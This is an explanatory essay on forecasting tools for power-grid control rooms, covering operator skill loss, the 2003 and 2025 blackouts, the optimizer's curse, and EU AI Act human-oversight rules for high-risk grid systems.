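In the last part of the first life-support experiment, everyone worked without an aid again. The students who had used one diagnosed faults as well as they had at the start, and faster. Those who had carried out the actions themselves had improved with practice at controlling the oxygen during a repair, while those whose aid had carried out the actions for them had become slightly worse at it. The difference was statistically significant but not large.

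Manzey and colleagues cite a similar result from a planning task studied by Endsley and Kiris. People took longer to decide once they had to work without their decision aid again, and those whose expert system had acted with their consent slowed the most. Manzey and colleagues also cite a contrasting result from an experiment by Lorenz and others. People whose aid acted unless they vetoed it coped better when it failed completely, apparently because they had spent more time checking its diagnoses. That group always had a fixed period in which to use the veto, so the extra time may explain the difference.

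These results suggest that people keep the skills they continue to use. The students with a diagnostic aid still opened nearly all the readings they would have needed to find the fault themselves, so they were practising diagnosis even while the aid did it for them. People can think they understand a task without having practised it. *Trusting the Tool* reports recent research on office work with AI language models, which found that fluent help left people feeling that they understood a great deal when they had learned the least.

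With option forecasts, the skill most at risk is predicting how the plant will respond. Operators could practise it by guessing the result before they read the forecast, or by checking afterwards whether the pressure matches the forecast. A laboratory experiment lasting a few hours can't show whether they would keep doing this. Manzey and colleagues point out that skill loss at work develops over months and years, so the small effect they found may understate it.

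## The 2003 blackout and the ways option forecasts fail

The experimenters in those studies decided when an aid would fail. In a working control room, a forecast usually fails because of something like an outdated database entry or a setting that somebody forgot to restore. Both happened in the American Midwest on 14 August 2003, in the hours before a blackout that hit eight US states and Ontario, an area with about 50 million people. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) reconstructs that afternoon almost minute by minute.

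The software that failed was conventional, not AI, and it forecast what would happen if equipment broke down rather than if an operator took a particular action. But a tool that forecasts the outcomes of options needs the same live data and the same kind of grid model, so it can fail in the same ways.

### An afternoon without N-1 analysis

The utility FirstEnergy ran the grid around Cleveland and Akron in northern Ohio. Its reliability coordinator, the Midwest ISO (MISO), monitored the grids of several utilities and was supposed to warn them of trouble. MISO's state estimator combined measurements with a model of the network to estimate the voltages and the flow on every line. The N-1 analysis then started from that estimate. MISO normally ran the estimator every five minutes, but it considered both tools to be still under development.

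If a state estimator's model includes a line that has disconnected, the flows it calculates won't match the measurements. This happened at about 12:15, because nobody had updated the status of one line. An analyst corrected the status and had a good N-1 analysis by 13:07. He had switched off the automatic runs while he looked for the problem, and he went to lunch without switching them back on.

Staff discovered this at about 14:40 and restarted the automatic runs, but the estimator failed again. Another line, Stuart–Atlanta in southern Ohio, had touched a tree and disconnected at 14:02, but MISO's model didn't receive the line's status automatically. At 15:09, an engineer suggested that this line was the problem, but a MISO operator replied, mistakenly, that it was in service. The engineer spent the next 20 minutes trying to get a result with the line still in the model. Then the operator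 called PJM, the neighbouring reliability coordinator, and learned that the line was out.

| Time | The grid | MISO | FirstEnergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:15 | | Estimator stops matching the measurements | |
| 13:07 | | N-1 analysis works by hand, automatic runs stay off | |
| 13:31 | A large power station unit at Eastlake shuts down | No N-1 analysis | No N-1 analysis |
| 14:02 | Stuart–Atlanta line disconnects | Model still includes the line | |
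| 14:14 | | | Last valid alarm arrives |
| 14:40 | | Automatic runs restart, estimator fails again | Main alarm server fails a minute later |
| 15:05 | Harding–Chamberlin line disconnects | No N-1 analysis | No alarm |
| 15:32 | Hanna–Juniper line disconnects | No N-1 analysis | No alarm |
| 15:41 | Star–South Canton line disconnects | N-1 analysis works by hand | Operator reports the computer problem a minute later |
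| 16:04 | | N-1 analysis runs automatically again | |
| 16:06 | Sammis–Star line disconnects and the cascade begins | | |

The missing N-1 analysis mattered most after the Harding–Chamberlin line failed at 15:05. Until then, according to the investigators' modelling, FirstEnergy's grid could have survived the loss of any single element. Afterwards, losing the Hanna–Juniper line would push another line past its emergency limit, and Hanna–Juniper failed 26 minutes later. A working analysis would therefore have given at most 26 minutes' warning. Industry rules allowed operators 30 minutes to make the grid secure again, so operators who followed the rules might still have been too late.

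A box in the Task Force's report on who knew what contradicts this timeline. According to the box, which cites an interview at MISO, the N-1 analysis showed several hundred violations at around 15:00, including some on FirstEnergy's grid. If this is right, MISO had some results, but the list was so long that the important entries would have been hard to pick out.

### Silent alarms and ringing telephones

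Separately, FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled shortly after 14:14. The server it ran on failed at 14:41, the stalled software moved to a backup server, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. Technicians restarted the first server at 15:08, and diagnostics showed that every process was running. The alarms were still frozen, but the technicians didn't ask the operators whether any were coming through.

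The operators didn't know that the alarms had stopped, so they took the silence to mean that nothing was wrong. NERC, which wrote the industry's reliability standards, reported in *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) that more than 90 minutes passed before the operators began to suspect the alarm system. FirstEnergy had its own N-1 software but didn't use it routinely, and nobody ran it after the Eastlake unit shut down.

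FirstEnergy's control system kept collecting valid measurements and sending them to MISO and to American Electric Power (AEP), a neighbouring utility. An operator who knew the alarms had failed could have searched the live data by hand, though this would have been slow because screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds took up to 59 seconds at times. Operators could also have spotted a problem from the strip charts on the wall, where the pens drew flat lines because the computer had stopped sending new values. The investigators found no sign that anyone noticed the flat lines.

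The operators got more information from phone calls. At 14:32, AEP called about Star–South Canton, a line between the two companies that had disconnected and reconnected five minutes earlier. FirstEnergy's operator had seen nothing. AEP called again at 15:19 with confirmation from equipment at the substation, and the operator answered that he had received no alarms and so saw no problem. Soon after 15:35, staff at the Perry nuclear plant reported a spike on its main transformer. They called twice more over about the next ten minutes, the last time to warn that the plant was close to shutting down. At 15:56, FirstEnergy's staff still believed that AEP had lost something important.

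The operators were dismissing accurate reports because of outdated information on their screens, but not every report was right. A tree-trimming crew saw a line touch a tree but named the wrong line, and the operator could see power still flowing on the line they named. The operators needed to check each call against measurements, and they rarely told one another about the calls they had taken. They kept separate handwritten logs, and one of them worked across the hall.

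MISO also had the evidence it needed. When the Harding–Chamberlin line disconnected, MISO's screens showed that certain circuit breakers had opened, but didn't name the line. An operator had to look up which line the breakers belonged to, and nobody did until that evening.

### From failed calculations to failed forecasts

MISO had another forecasting tool, which monitored "flowgates", groups of lines with limited capacity. After 15:05, its model still included Harding–Chamberlin, which was out of service, so it did not predict the overload that would follow the loss of Hanna–Juniper. The state estimator's model also included a line that was no longer in service, but the estimator compared its model with many measurements and failed to produce a usable result, which at least alerted the staff to a problem. The flowgate monitor produced a result that looked ordinary. An option forecast based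 on stale or missing inputs would also look ordinary unless its designers added a similar comparison.

Some inputs were slow because the shared data exchange that utilities used to report disconnected lines had no deadline. While some utilities sent updates immediately, others sent them once a day.

A forecast can fail even with up-to-date inputs if the *model is wrong*. FirstEnergy assumed that a wind of 1.9 metres a second would cool many of its lines when it calculated how much power they could carry. In parts of the Akron area that afternoon, the wind was between 0 and 0.6 metres a second. A display could have forecast the load on a line correctly and still overstated how much more the line could safely take. Dagle's slides on past blackouts describe an earlier one in which generators responded less strongly to falling voltage than planning studies had assumed.

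An *action may not happen as the forecast assumes*. The stuck nitrogen valve is the simplest case, but an action can also take effect too late. At 15:35, AEP asked PJM for 350 megawatts of "transmission loading relief" (cuts to scheduled power transfers between companies) for the Star–South Canton line. Such cuts usually take effect 30 to 60 minutes after the order, but the line failed within seven minutes of the request. A forecast of the line's load after the cuts would have been useless unless it also showed how long they would take to work.

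Worse, the cuts would hardly have reduced the load. Using a calculator that had been fully available that afternoon, the investigators found that the scheduled transfers contributed very little to the overload. Most of the power on the line was going to local customers, so the only effective remedy was for FirstEnergy to cut off many of them around Cleveland. This was a *good option that nobody listed*. FirstEnergy had a plan for disconnecting customers, but it was designed mainly for shortages of electricity rather than overloaded lines. A table of option forecasts might have helped by showing that loading relief would achieve almost nothing and listing the unwelcome alternative next to it.

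The same table could have missed an *outcome that nobody modelled*. Harding–Chamberlin was carrying only 44% of its rated load when it failed, because a tree had grown into the space below it. On a display of line loads, it would have looked like one of the safest lines in the area. N-1 analysis gives some protection against this, because it assumes that a line can fail for any reason. But it covers only one failure at a time, and FirstEnergy lost three major lines in 36 minutes.

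### The Iberian blackout of 2025

Twenty-two years later, Spain and Portugal had a blackout in which a forecast of side effects might have been useful, although software was not the main problem. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a set of slides from the association of European grid operators, describes the blackout as the first of its kind caused by excessive voltage. The first large loss of generation came at 12:32:57, and within 24 seconds the lines to France and Morocco had disconnected.

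Nobody can compare options in 24 seconds, so any useful forecast would have had to come earlier, while operators were dealing with oscillations, which are rhythmic swings in power and voltage across a grid. The French and Spanish operators damped the oscillations by following an agreed procedure, but this also left the lines more lightly loaded, which tends to raise the voltage. During the oscillations, the voltage had at times been too low, so the Spanish operators had disconnected some of their shunt reactors, devices that lower voltage. They had to reconnect these by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, with no time to add the rest.

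Bialek (2026), in *Iberian blackout*, thinks overlooked interactions between oscillations and voltage stability directly caused the blackout. A display that forecast only the oscillations would have made the damping measures look entirely successful. If Bialek is right, a useful option forecast would have needed to model oscillations and voltage stability together and show voltage in its own column.

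It would also have needed realistic assumptions about the power stations. Red Eléctrica (2025), which runs the Spanish high-voltage grid, reports that its daily calculations assumed all generators would meet their obligations. ENTSO-E's panel found that some conventional generators did not follow the requirements for controlling voltage. Red Eléctrica has an interest in stressing this, and the panel says its report doesn't assign liability. Still, a control room can check this kind of assumption by comparing the reactive power each station is supposed to absorb with what it is absorbing.

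ENTSO-E's slides don't mention look-ahead tools. The summary on the investigation's web page, ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, recommends better monitoring, closer coordination and more exchange of data. Digital Substation, a trade publication, lists a more closely related recommendation, which is to monitor in real time how much capacity for voltage control remains, with early alerts. The full report has 472 pages, and these summaries aren't enough to tell whether it discusses forecasts of the outcomes of operators' actions. In its own analysis of the blackout, the research institute EPRI says that both day-ahead and real-time simulations depend on accurate models and timely reassessment. MISO had difficulty with these in 2003.

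### Forecasts that nobody tests

Two problems remain even when the data are current and the software runs normally. The first is that events test only the forecast for the option the operator chooses, as at the solvent tank. If an operator picks one of GridOptions' 20 to 30 strategies, the operator can see the next day how good that forecast was, but learns almost nothing about how good the other forecasts were.

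This makes some errors much easier to discover than others. If the software's forecast for an option is too favorable, operators will tend to choose that option and discover the error. If the forecast is too unfavorable, they will avoid the option, and the error can last for years. Suppose that splitting a certain substation would bring the most heavily loaded line down to 85% of its limit, but the software always forecasts 95%. Another option would bring it down to 90%, as the software correctly forecasts. The operators choose that option every evening, so every forecast they test is correct, and they don't discover that splitting the substation would reduce the load by another 5 percentage points.

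Even the forecast for doing nothing can't be tested once somebody acts. If an operator switches a line to prevent a forecast overload and no overload occurs, the switching may have worked or the forecast may have been wrong.

### Why the best-looking option disappoints

The other problem comes from choosing the option with the best forecast. A forecast can look good because the option is good or because the forecast happens to be too optimistic, so this choice favours overly optimistic forecasts as well as good options. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) analyses the effect it is named after, which can occur even when the forecasts are unbiased.

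Suppose a tool forecasts the load on a critical line under 25 options. All 25 would in fact lead to 95% of the limit, but each forecast has an independent error. The errors average zero and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The operator chooses the option with the lowest forecast load. On average, that forecast is too low by

$$d=\sigma\,m_n$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the errors and $m_n$ is the average of the largest of $n$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution. For 25 draws, $m_n$ is about 1.97, so $d$ is 4 × 1.97, or about 7.9 points. The screen shows 87%, and the line ends up at 95%.

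Unbiased forecasts can mislead by this much when there are many of them. Each forecast has only a 5% chance of being at least 6.6 points too low. But with 25 forecasts, the chance that at least one is that far off is $1-0.95^{25}$, or about 72%, and that forecast will probably be at the top of the sorted table.

| Options compared | Average of the largest draw | How much better the best-looking option appears than it is |
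|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 3 | 0.85 | 3.4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 6.2 points |
| 25 | 1.97 | 7.9 points |
| 30 | 2.04 | 8.2 points |

Most of the effect is already present with ten options, so shortening the list from 30 to 25 would hardly help. The effect also makes acting look better than it is. If doing nothing is one of the 25 equally good options, its forecast is right on average. The best forecast in the table will then be, on average, 7.9 points better than the one for doing nothing, although none of the actions would improve the outcome.

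In practice, the options' true loads differ, which reduces the disappointment. Suppose they vary around 95% with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the forecast errors are as before. The best-looking option will then have an average forecast of about 85% and an average result of about 91.5%. The forecast is still more than 6 points too low, but the operator is right to choose the option because its load is, on average, 3.5 points lower than that of the average option. However, if the limit for safe operation that evening is 90%, a forecast of 85% will make the option look safe when its average result is over the limit.

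In 2007, Smith and Winkler replaced some of their figures after finding an error in a simulation, but they confirmed that expected disappointment is smaller when the options' true values are further apart.

The remedy that Smith and Winkler propose is to adjust the forecasts with Bayesian methods, which combine each forecast with what is already known about options of that kind. In the simplest version, the software moves each forecast towards the average:

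$$\hat{x}=\mu+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(f-\mu)$$

Here $f$ is the forecast, $\mu$ the average load over all the options, $\tau$ the standard deviation of their true loads, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the forecast errors and $\hat{x}$ the adjusted forecast. With $\tau$ at 3 and $\sigma$ at 4, the fraction is 9/25, or 0.36. A forecast of 85%, 10 points better than average, is adjusted to 91.4%.

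If all the forecasts are equally uncertain, the adjustment leaves their order unchanged. Otherwise it can change the choice. Suppose option A has a forecast of 86% with a standard deviation of 4 points, and option B has a forecast of 88% with a standard deviation of 1 point, perhaps because operators have used it many times. After the adjustment, A is at 91.8% and B is at 88.7%, so B has the lower figure and is the better choice. The adjustment requires estimates of $\tau$ and $\sigma$, and for a switching plan that nobody has used, both may be guesses.

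### Errors that all the options share

The calculation assumed that the 25 errors were independent. On a power grid, they usually aren't, because all the forecasts use the same weather forecast, production schedules and network model. If load across the region is higher than forecast, every option may turn out worse by about the same amount.

An error that shifts every forecast equally doesn't affect which option looks best, so it doesn't add to the optimiser's curse. Suppose each forecast's error still has a standard deviation of 4 points, but the shared part has a standard deviation of 3.5 and the part specific to the option has one of 2. (Variances add up, and 3.5² + 2² is about 4².) Only the specific part adds to the curse, so the best-looking of 25 equally good options now appears, on average, 2 × 1.97, or 3.9, points better than it is, which is half as much as before.

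But comparing options still can't reveal the error they share. On about one evening in 13, that error alone will make all 25 results more than 5 points worse than forecast. If the forecasts are unbiased, the shared errors average out over many evenings, whereas the curse keeps making the chosen forecast too optimistic. The shared error is therefore mainly a danger on individual evenings, when the operator needs a reserve or a backup plan.

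A shared mistake in the inputs can also affect the options differently. At the invented Dutch substation, one wrong solar forecast made the better of two configurations look worse. So comparing options may not cancel out the errors they share.

### Checks on a forecast in use

A well-designed screen would show some of these failures. The simplest addition is the age of the data behind each forecast. The display should calculate that age from the time of measurement, not the time the screen was last drawn, since FirstEnergy's strip charts kept moving with old values on them. It should also use the oldest input that matters, because a forecast calculated ten seconds ago may still depend on a line status from the previous day.

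The screen should also show the main assumptions and the live readings that would disprove them. The flowgate monitor could have displayed a note such as "assumes Harding–Chamberlin in service" beside the state of that line's circuit breakers. MISO had that information, but not in a form its operators could use at a glance. The software could also check the assumption against the breaker readings and mark the forecast as invalid when the breakers are open. Designers can do this only for assumptions they have thought of, which is a reason to show more live data than the forecast seems to need.

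After the restart of FirstEnergy's server, technicians confirmed that the programs were running but not that an alarm would reach an operator. Control-room staff can check a forecasting tool for a similar fault after every repair by giving it a case with a known answer and confirming that the answer appears on the operator's screen.

Uncertainty is harder to display well. Laios's ingot-scheduling experiments with students offer some support for showing intervals, even rough ones. But those intervals described an input to the students' plans, while a table of options would have to show uncertainty about results. Without a test, it would be unwise to assume that grid operators would benefit too.

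Showing intervals side by side can also mislead operators. For example, two options picked in advance might have forecasts of 88% and 93%, each with a standard deviation of 4 points. Their 80% intervals run from about 83% to 93% and from 88% to 98%. Because the intervals overlap, an operator might conclude that the options are nearly equal. But the probability that the first is better is about 81% if the errors are independent, and about 96% if they are mostly shared, as in the earlier example. The intervals on the screen are the same in both cases. To help operators choose between options, the display should therefore show the uncertainty of the difference. The separate intervals are still useful for judging whether either option is safe.

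Control-room staff can estimate these uncertainties by scoring past forecasts. They need to record what the tool forecast at the time, because rerunning it with a corrected model would make the old forecasts look better than they were. They should also score each kind of action and each forecast horizon separately, because an average over hundreds of quiet evenings is a poor guide to the tool's accuracy on a rare emergency measure. With errors of 4 points, establishing a consistent bias of 2 points with reasonable confidence takes about 16 results, and operators may not use a particular measure 16 times in a career.

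The optimiser's curse makes it harder to score a tool on the options people choose. In the example with 25 equally good options, a record of the chosen forecasts would make the tool look 7.9 points too optimistic. If an engineer then added 7.9 points to every forecast, the other 24 options would look worse than they are and the order would stay the same. The engineer would also need results for the rejected options to see that the forecasts were unbiased.

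Simulation can supply approximate outcomes for the rejected options. The next day, staff rerun the model for every option with the measured weather, production and consumption. Suppose the chosen option had a forecast of 87%, the line reached 96%, and the new run gives 94%. Wrong inputs then account for 7 points of the 9-point error, and the model for the other 2. The new run also shows which rejected options would have been better with accurate inputs. It would have revealed the 5 points lost at the substation in the earlier example if a bad input was the cause, but not if the model was wrong, because both runs would contain the same mistake.

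The Task Force used this method on the option that FirstEnergy never tried, cutting off demand around Cleveland and Akron. In the simulation, cutting 500 megawatts before 15:41 reduced the load on the Star–South Canton line from 91% to 87% of its emergency rating, and cutting twice as much reduced it to 81%. The simulation also indicated that these cuts would have kept in service the Sammis–Star line, whose failure began the cascade. It was uncertain whether they would have saved Star–South Canton, because a tree under that line had already caused it to disconnect twice that afternoon. The investigators learned this from relay records and from inspecting the ground beneath the line, not from the simulation.

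## What the EU AI Act requires of the person overseeing

The EU's AI Act, published in July 2024, requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. It divides this duty between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. If a software company sold a forecasting tool to a grid company, the software company would be the provider and the grid company the deployer. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively, and Article 26 requires the deployer to assign suitable people to do so.

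### Five abilities

The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, lists what the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to do:

- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies, faults and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
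- intervene in its operation, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state.

The provider must enable all this "as appropriate and proportionate". It can build measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to take, or both. The warning about automation bias applies particularly to systems that give people "information or recommendations" for decisions, so a table of option forecasts isn't exempt just because the operator makes the choice.

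According to Compliance Kit's practitioner guide *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*, Article 26 requires overseers to have competence, training and authority. In a grid control room, an operator who needs a manager's permission to pay for redispatch has less practical authority to reject a cheap switching plan than one who can order redispatch alone.

### Which control rooms the Act covers

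A control-room tool can be high-risk through Annex III or Annex I of the Act. Annex III lists sensitive uses, and its second point covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Annex I lists EU product-safety laws.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets these rules. It published the draft in May and took comments until 23 July. Florence School of Regulation's *The AI Act in the electricity sector* expects the final version by the end of 2026 and notes that such guidelines aren't legally binding.

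| Control room | Position under the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| Electricity grid | High-risk under Annex III if the tool is a safety component |
| Nuclear power plant | Nuclear production is outside the Annex III point, but the plant's electricity components could be inside it |
| Air traffic or rail | Outside the Annex III point, but possibly high-risk through Annex I |
| Chemical plant or oil refinery | Not among the listed sectors, so high-risk only by another route |

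The formaldehyde plant's adviser would therefore fall outside the infrastructure rules, however dangerous its mistakes. Whether the rules cover a grid tool depends mainly on the term "safety component". The original Article 3 defined this as a component that fulfils a safety function, or one whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, changed the definition. The Commission had already considered that change in its draft, according to a marked-up copy from the software industry association BSA.

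In the draft, the European Commission counts a system as a safety component only if it directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure against risks that would injure people or damage property. Systems that only inform, support or optimise don't qualify. The user must also be a company that a member state has designated as critical under a separate directive, so the same tool could be high-risk at one grid company and not at another.

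### A congestion adviser on the borderline

Suppose a neural network monitors a high-voltage grid, warns of overloads 30 minutes ahead, and forecasts the highest N-1 load for each of five switching actions. The operator picks an action and carries it out. The grid company is a designated critical entity. (With a tool like GridOptions, which doesn't use machine learning, there would be an earlier question of whether it is an AI system at all. The Act's definition requires a system to infer how to generate its outputs.)

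The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples of systems that are high-risk and systems that are not, and the adviser resembles several of them. One high-risk system detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about critical functions such as load distribution and grid stability. One system that is not high-risk predicts outages and warns the control room so that an operator can switch loads in time. Another that is not high-risk detects anomalies in grid data for an operator to check, and it is hard to distinguish from the high-risk example.

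The Commission excludes the outage predictor because it is one precaution among several and "only enriches the decision-making options" of the operator. The Commission also says that a false warning would not create an outage. This reasoning is weaker for option forecasts, because they can lead an operator to take a harmful action. At the invented Dutch substation, a wrong solar forecast made opening the coupler look safe when it would have left a line exposed to a 120% load.

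The provider can't avoid the high-risk category just by leaving the decision to a person, because the European Commission states elsewhere in the draft that human involvement doesn't change whether a system's purpose falls under Annex III. The provider would have to argue that the advisory tool doesn't protect the grid directly. But the main reason it doesn't is that a person has to act on its output, so this argument is hard to separate from the argument that a person makes the decision.

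Backup systems are also relevant, because protective relays can disconnect an overloaded line before heat damages it. The provider could argue that the relays protect the grid physically and that bad advice would at worst interrupt the supply. However, the Commission says the purpose of the infrastructure category includes preventing both danger to people and large disruptions to social and economic life. A long blackout can cause both, even if no line is damaged.

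Small changes to the adviser would make the answer clearer. If it planned only the next day's switching to reduce redispatch costs, and separate software checked every plan for safety, it would probably count as optimisation. If the provider sold it as a replacement for the existing N-1 analysis, the case for classifying it as high-risk would be much stronger, and stronger still if the adviser operated the switches itself.

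Eurelectric, the European electricity industry association, wants a narrow category. It asked the Commission to leave out supportive algorithms, arguing that a broad definition would add compliance work without adding safety. The Florence School of Regulation reports that other stakeholders and researchers think the definition already leaves out too much. Under the narrow definition, the duty to design for oversight would not apply to a congestion adviser, even though operators rely on such software to judge whether an action is safe.

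### Exceptions for minor tasks

A provider whose system falls under Annex III can still exempt it under Article 6(3) if the system does only one of four things:

- performs a narrow procedural task;
- improves the result of a human activity that is already complete;
- detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing the completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
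- prepares for an assessment.

The provider itself judges whether an exception applies. The European Commission's draft limits the exception for preparatory tasks, which seems closest to what option forecasts do, to general input such as references to the relevant rules. It excludes specific recommendations and evaluations of the case at hand. A row that forecasts an 80% load after a particular switching action evaluates that action in a specific situation, so the exception probably wouldn't apply even if the tool recommended nothing. Scoring or ranking data also tends to rule out the exception for procedural tasks.

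A tool that only checked an operator's finished plan would have a better chance of qualifying for an exception. The Commission accepts systems that flag errors in completed human work, but not systems that propose a substantially different solution, so a what-if check might qualify where a "what-else" tool would not. The law firm McCann FitzGerald, in its briefing *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), expects the exceptions to matter little in this sector, because a system that directly protects infrastructure does more than the minor tasks they describe.

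### From December 2027

The duties for high-risk systems under Annex III, including grid tools, apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI in products covered by Annex I apply from 2 August 2028. Both dates are from European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Before the Omnibus, the Annex III date was 2 August 2026.

One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. A system that conforms to a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. By October 2026, the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The new dates are fixed regardless, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension if standards are late.

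If a high-risk system enters service before the date these rules take effect for its type, they apply to it only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. In 2028, a grid company could therefore be running two similar advisory systems, with Article 14 applying only to the newer one.

### Article 14 and a table of forecasts

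If the congestion adviser counted as high-risk, its provider would have to turn the five abilities into features of a control-room display. The right-hand column below is an interpretation, since Article 14 doesn't mention option forecasts.

| Ability | Difficulty with option forecasts | What the operator would need |
|---|---|---|
| Understand and monitor | Only the chosen action's forecast meets reality | The model's inputs and omissions, and its record for each kind of action |
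| Stay aware of automation bias | A complete table looks as if someone has already done the checking | Practice with forecasts that are wrong |
| Interpret the output | "80%" could mean the present load, the load after a failure, or a probability | A plain label and the assumptions behind the figure |
| Disregard or override | Every row may share the same error | Information from outside the model, and time to use it |
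| Stop the system | The grid keeps running when the adviser stops | Another way to check the grid, and no old forecasts left on the screen |

With training, an operator who sees only the forecasts can learn to interpret them in a limited sense, as when "80%" means the highest N-1 load if the expected sunshine and production schedules are right. But the table can't show whether those inputs are right this evening, so the operator has no reason to use the legal power to disregard the forecast on one evening rather than another.

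Article 14 doesn't explicitly require live data, but it is difficult to see how a provider of this kind of tool could meet the requirement for effective oversight without live data or some other independent source.

The stop button is a similar case, because stopping an advisory system takes information away from the operators, whereas stopping an automatic controller can remove a danger. An advisory system would be in a "safe state" if its screen clearly showed that it was off and the control-room staff could still do the N-1 analysis another way.

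### What would count as evidence

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper, describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist could confirm that the congestion adviser has a list of limitations, a warning about automation bias and an off switch, but operators could have all three and still follow every wrong forecast.

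A more convincing test would give operators a mix of sound and faulty forecasts and record what they did. It would need the sound ones because an operator who rejected every forecast would catch every fault. The provider would also need to compare the results with those of operators working without the tool, and to use faults that operators could detect from the information available to them.

Small numbers of operators limit what such a test can establish. If $n$ operators each face one faulty forecast and all of them catch it, the highest miss rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is

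$$m = 1-0.05^{1/n}$$

If all eight of TenneT's senior GridOptions users caught the fault, the true miss rate could still be as high as 31%. Lowering that limit to 10% would take 29 operators, all catching the fault. Showing each operator several faults would help, but less than showing each fault to a new operator, because one person's responses tend to be similar and catching the first fault makes people more careful with the next.

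A provider could pool results from several grid companies, though their control rooms differ. It could also keep collecting evidence after the sale by recording when operators overruled the adviser and whether they were right to.

### Awareness and design

Critics doubt that the Act should rely so heavily on human oversight. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that there is no evidence it works. That goes too far, since most of the students in Manzey and colleagues' experiments caught the aid's wrong diagnosis, though the rest missed it despite a warning to check. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, an interviewee named Walter criticises people who stop worrying about an AI system once a human is overseeing it.

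A more specific objection is that Article 14 requires that people be enabled to "remain aware" of automation bias, which is less than enabling them to resist it. If a display hides its assumptions, highlights the best figure and puts the live data on another screen, the design produces much of the bias, and a warning leaves the operator to overcome it. The operator may also get the blame when the forecast is wrong.

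Article 14 binds the provider first. Its opening paragraph requires the provider to design the system, with suitable interface tools, so that people can oversee it effectively. Awareness of bias is only one of the abilities the provider has to support in the person overseeing. Oversight also has to address reasonably foreseeable misuse. A provider can easily foresee that an operator might sort the table by N-1 load every evening and take the top row, so it could hardly dismiss that habit as the operator's own failing.

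The reply seems right about the wording, but its weakness is that a provider may leave some measures to the deployer and may try to address a design problem with a training course. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines this uneven division of responsibility between provider and deployer. The deployer controls some things the provider can't, such as how many alarms one operator has to handle and whether anyone has time to telephone a solar park. But a grid company can't train its staff to notice an assumption that the software never displays.

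Grid operators have asked for something close to the stronger reading. ENTSO-E (2025), responding to a consultation on AI in energy, called for mechanisms to guarantee that AI supports operators instead of displacing their oversight, and for clear rules on liability for control-room tools. The AI Act doesn't settle liability. According to the Florence School of Regulation, a claim for grid damage caused by a faulty AI system would depend on national law, which differs between member states.
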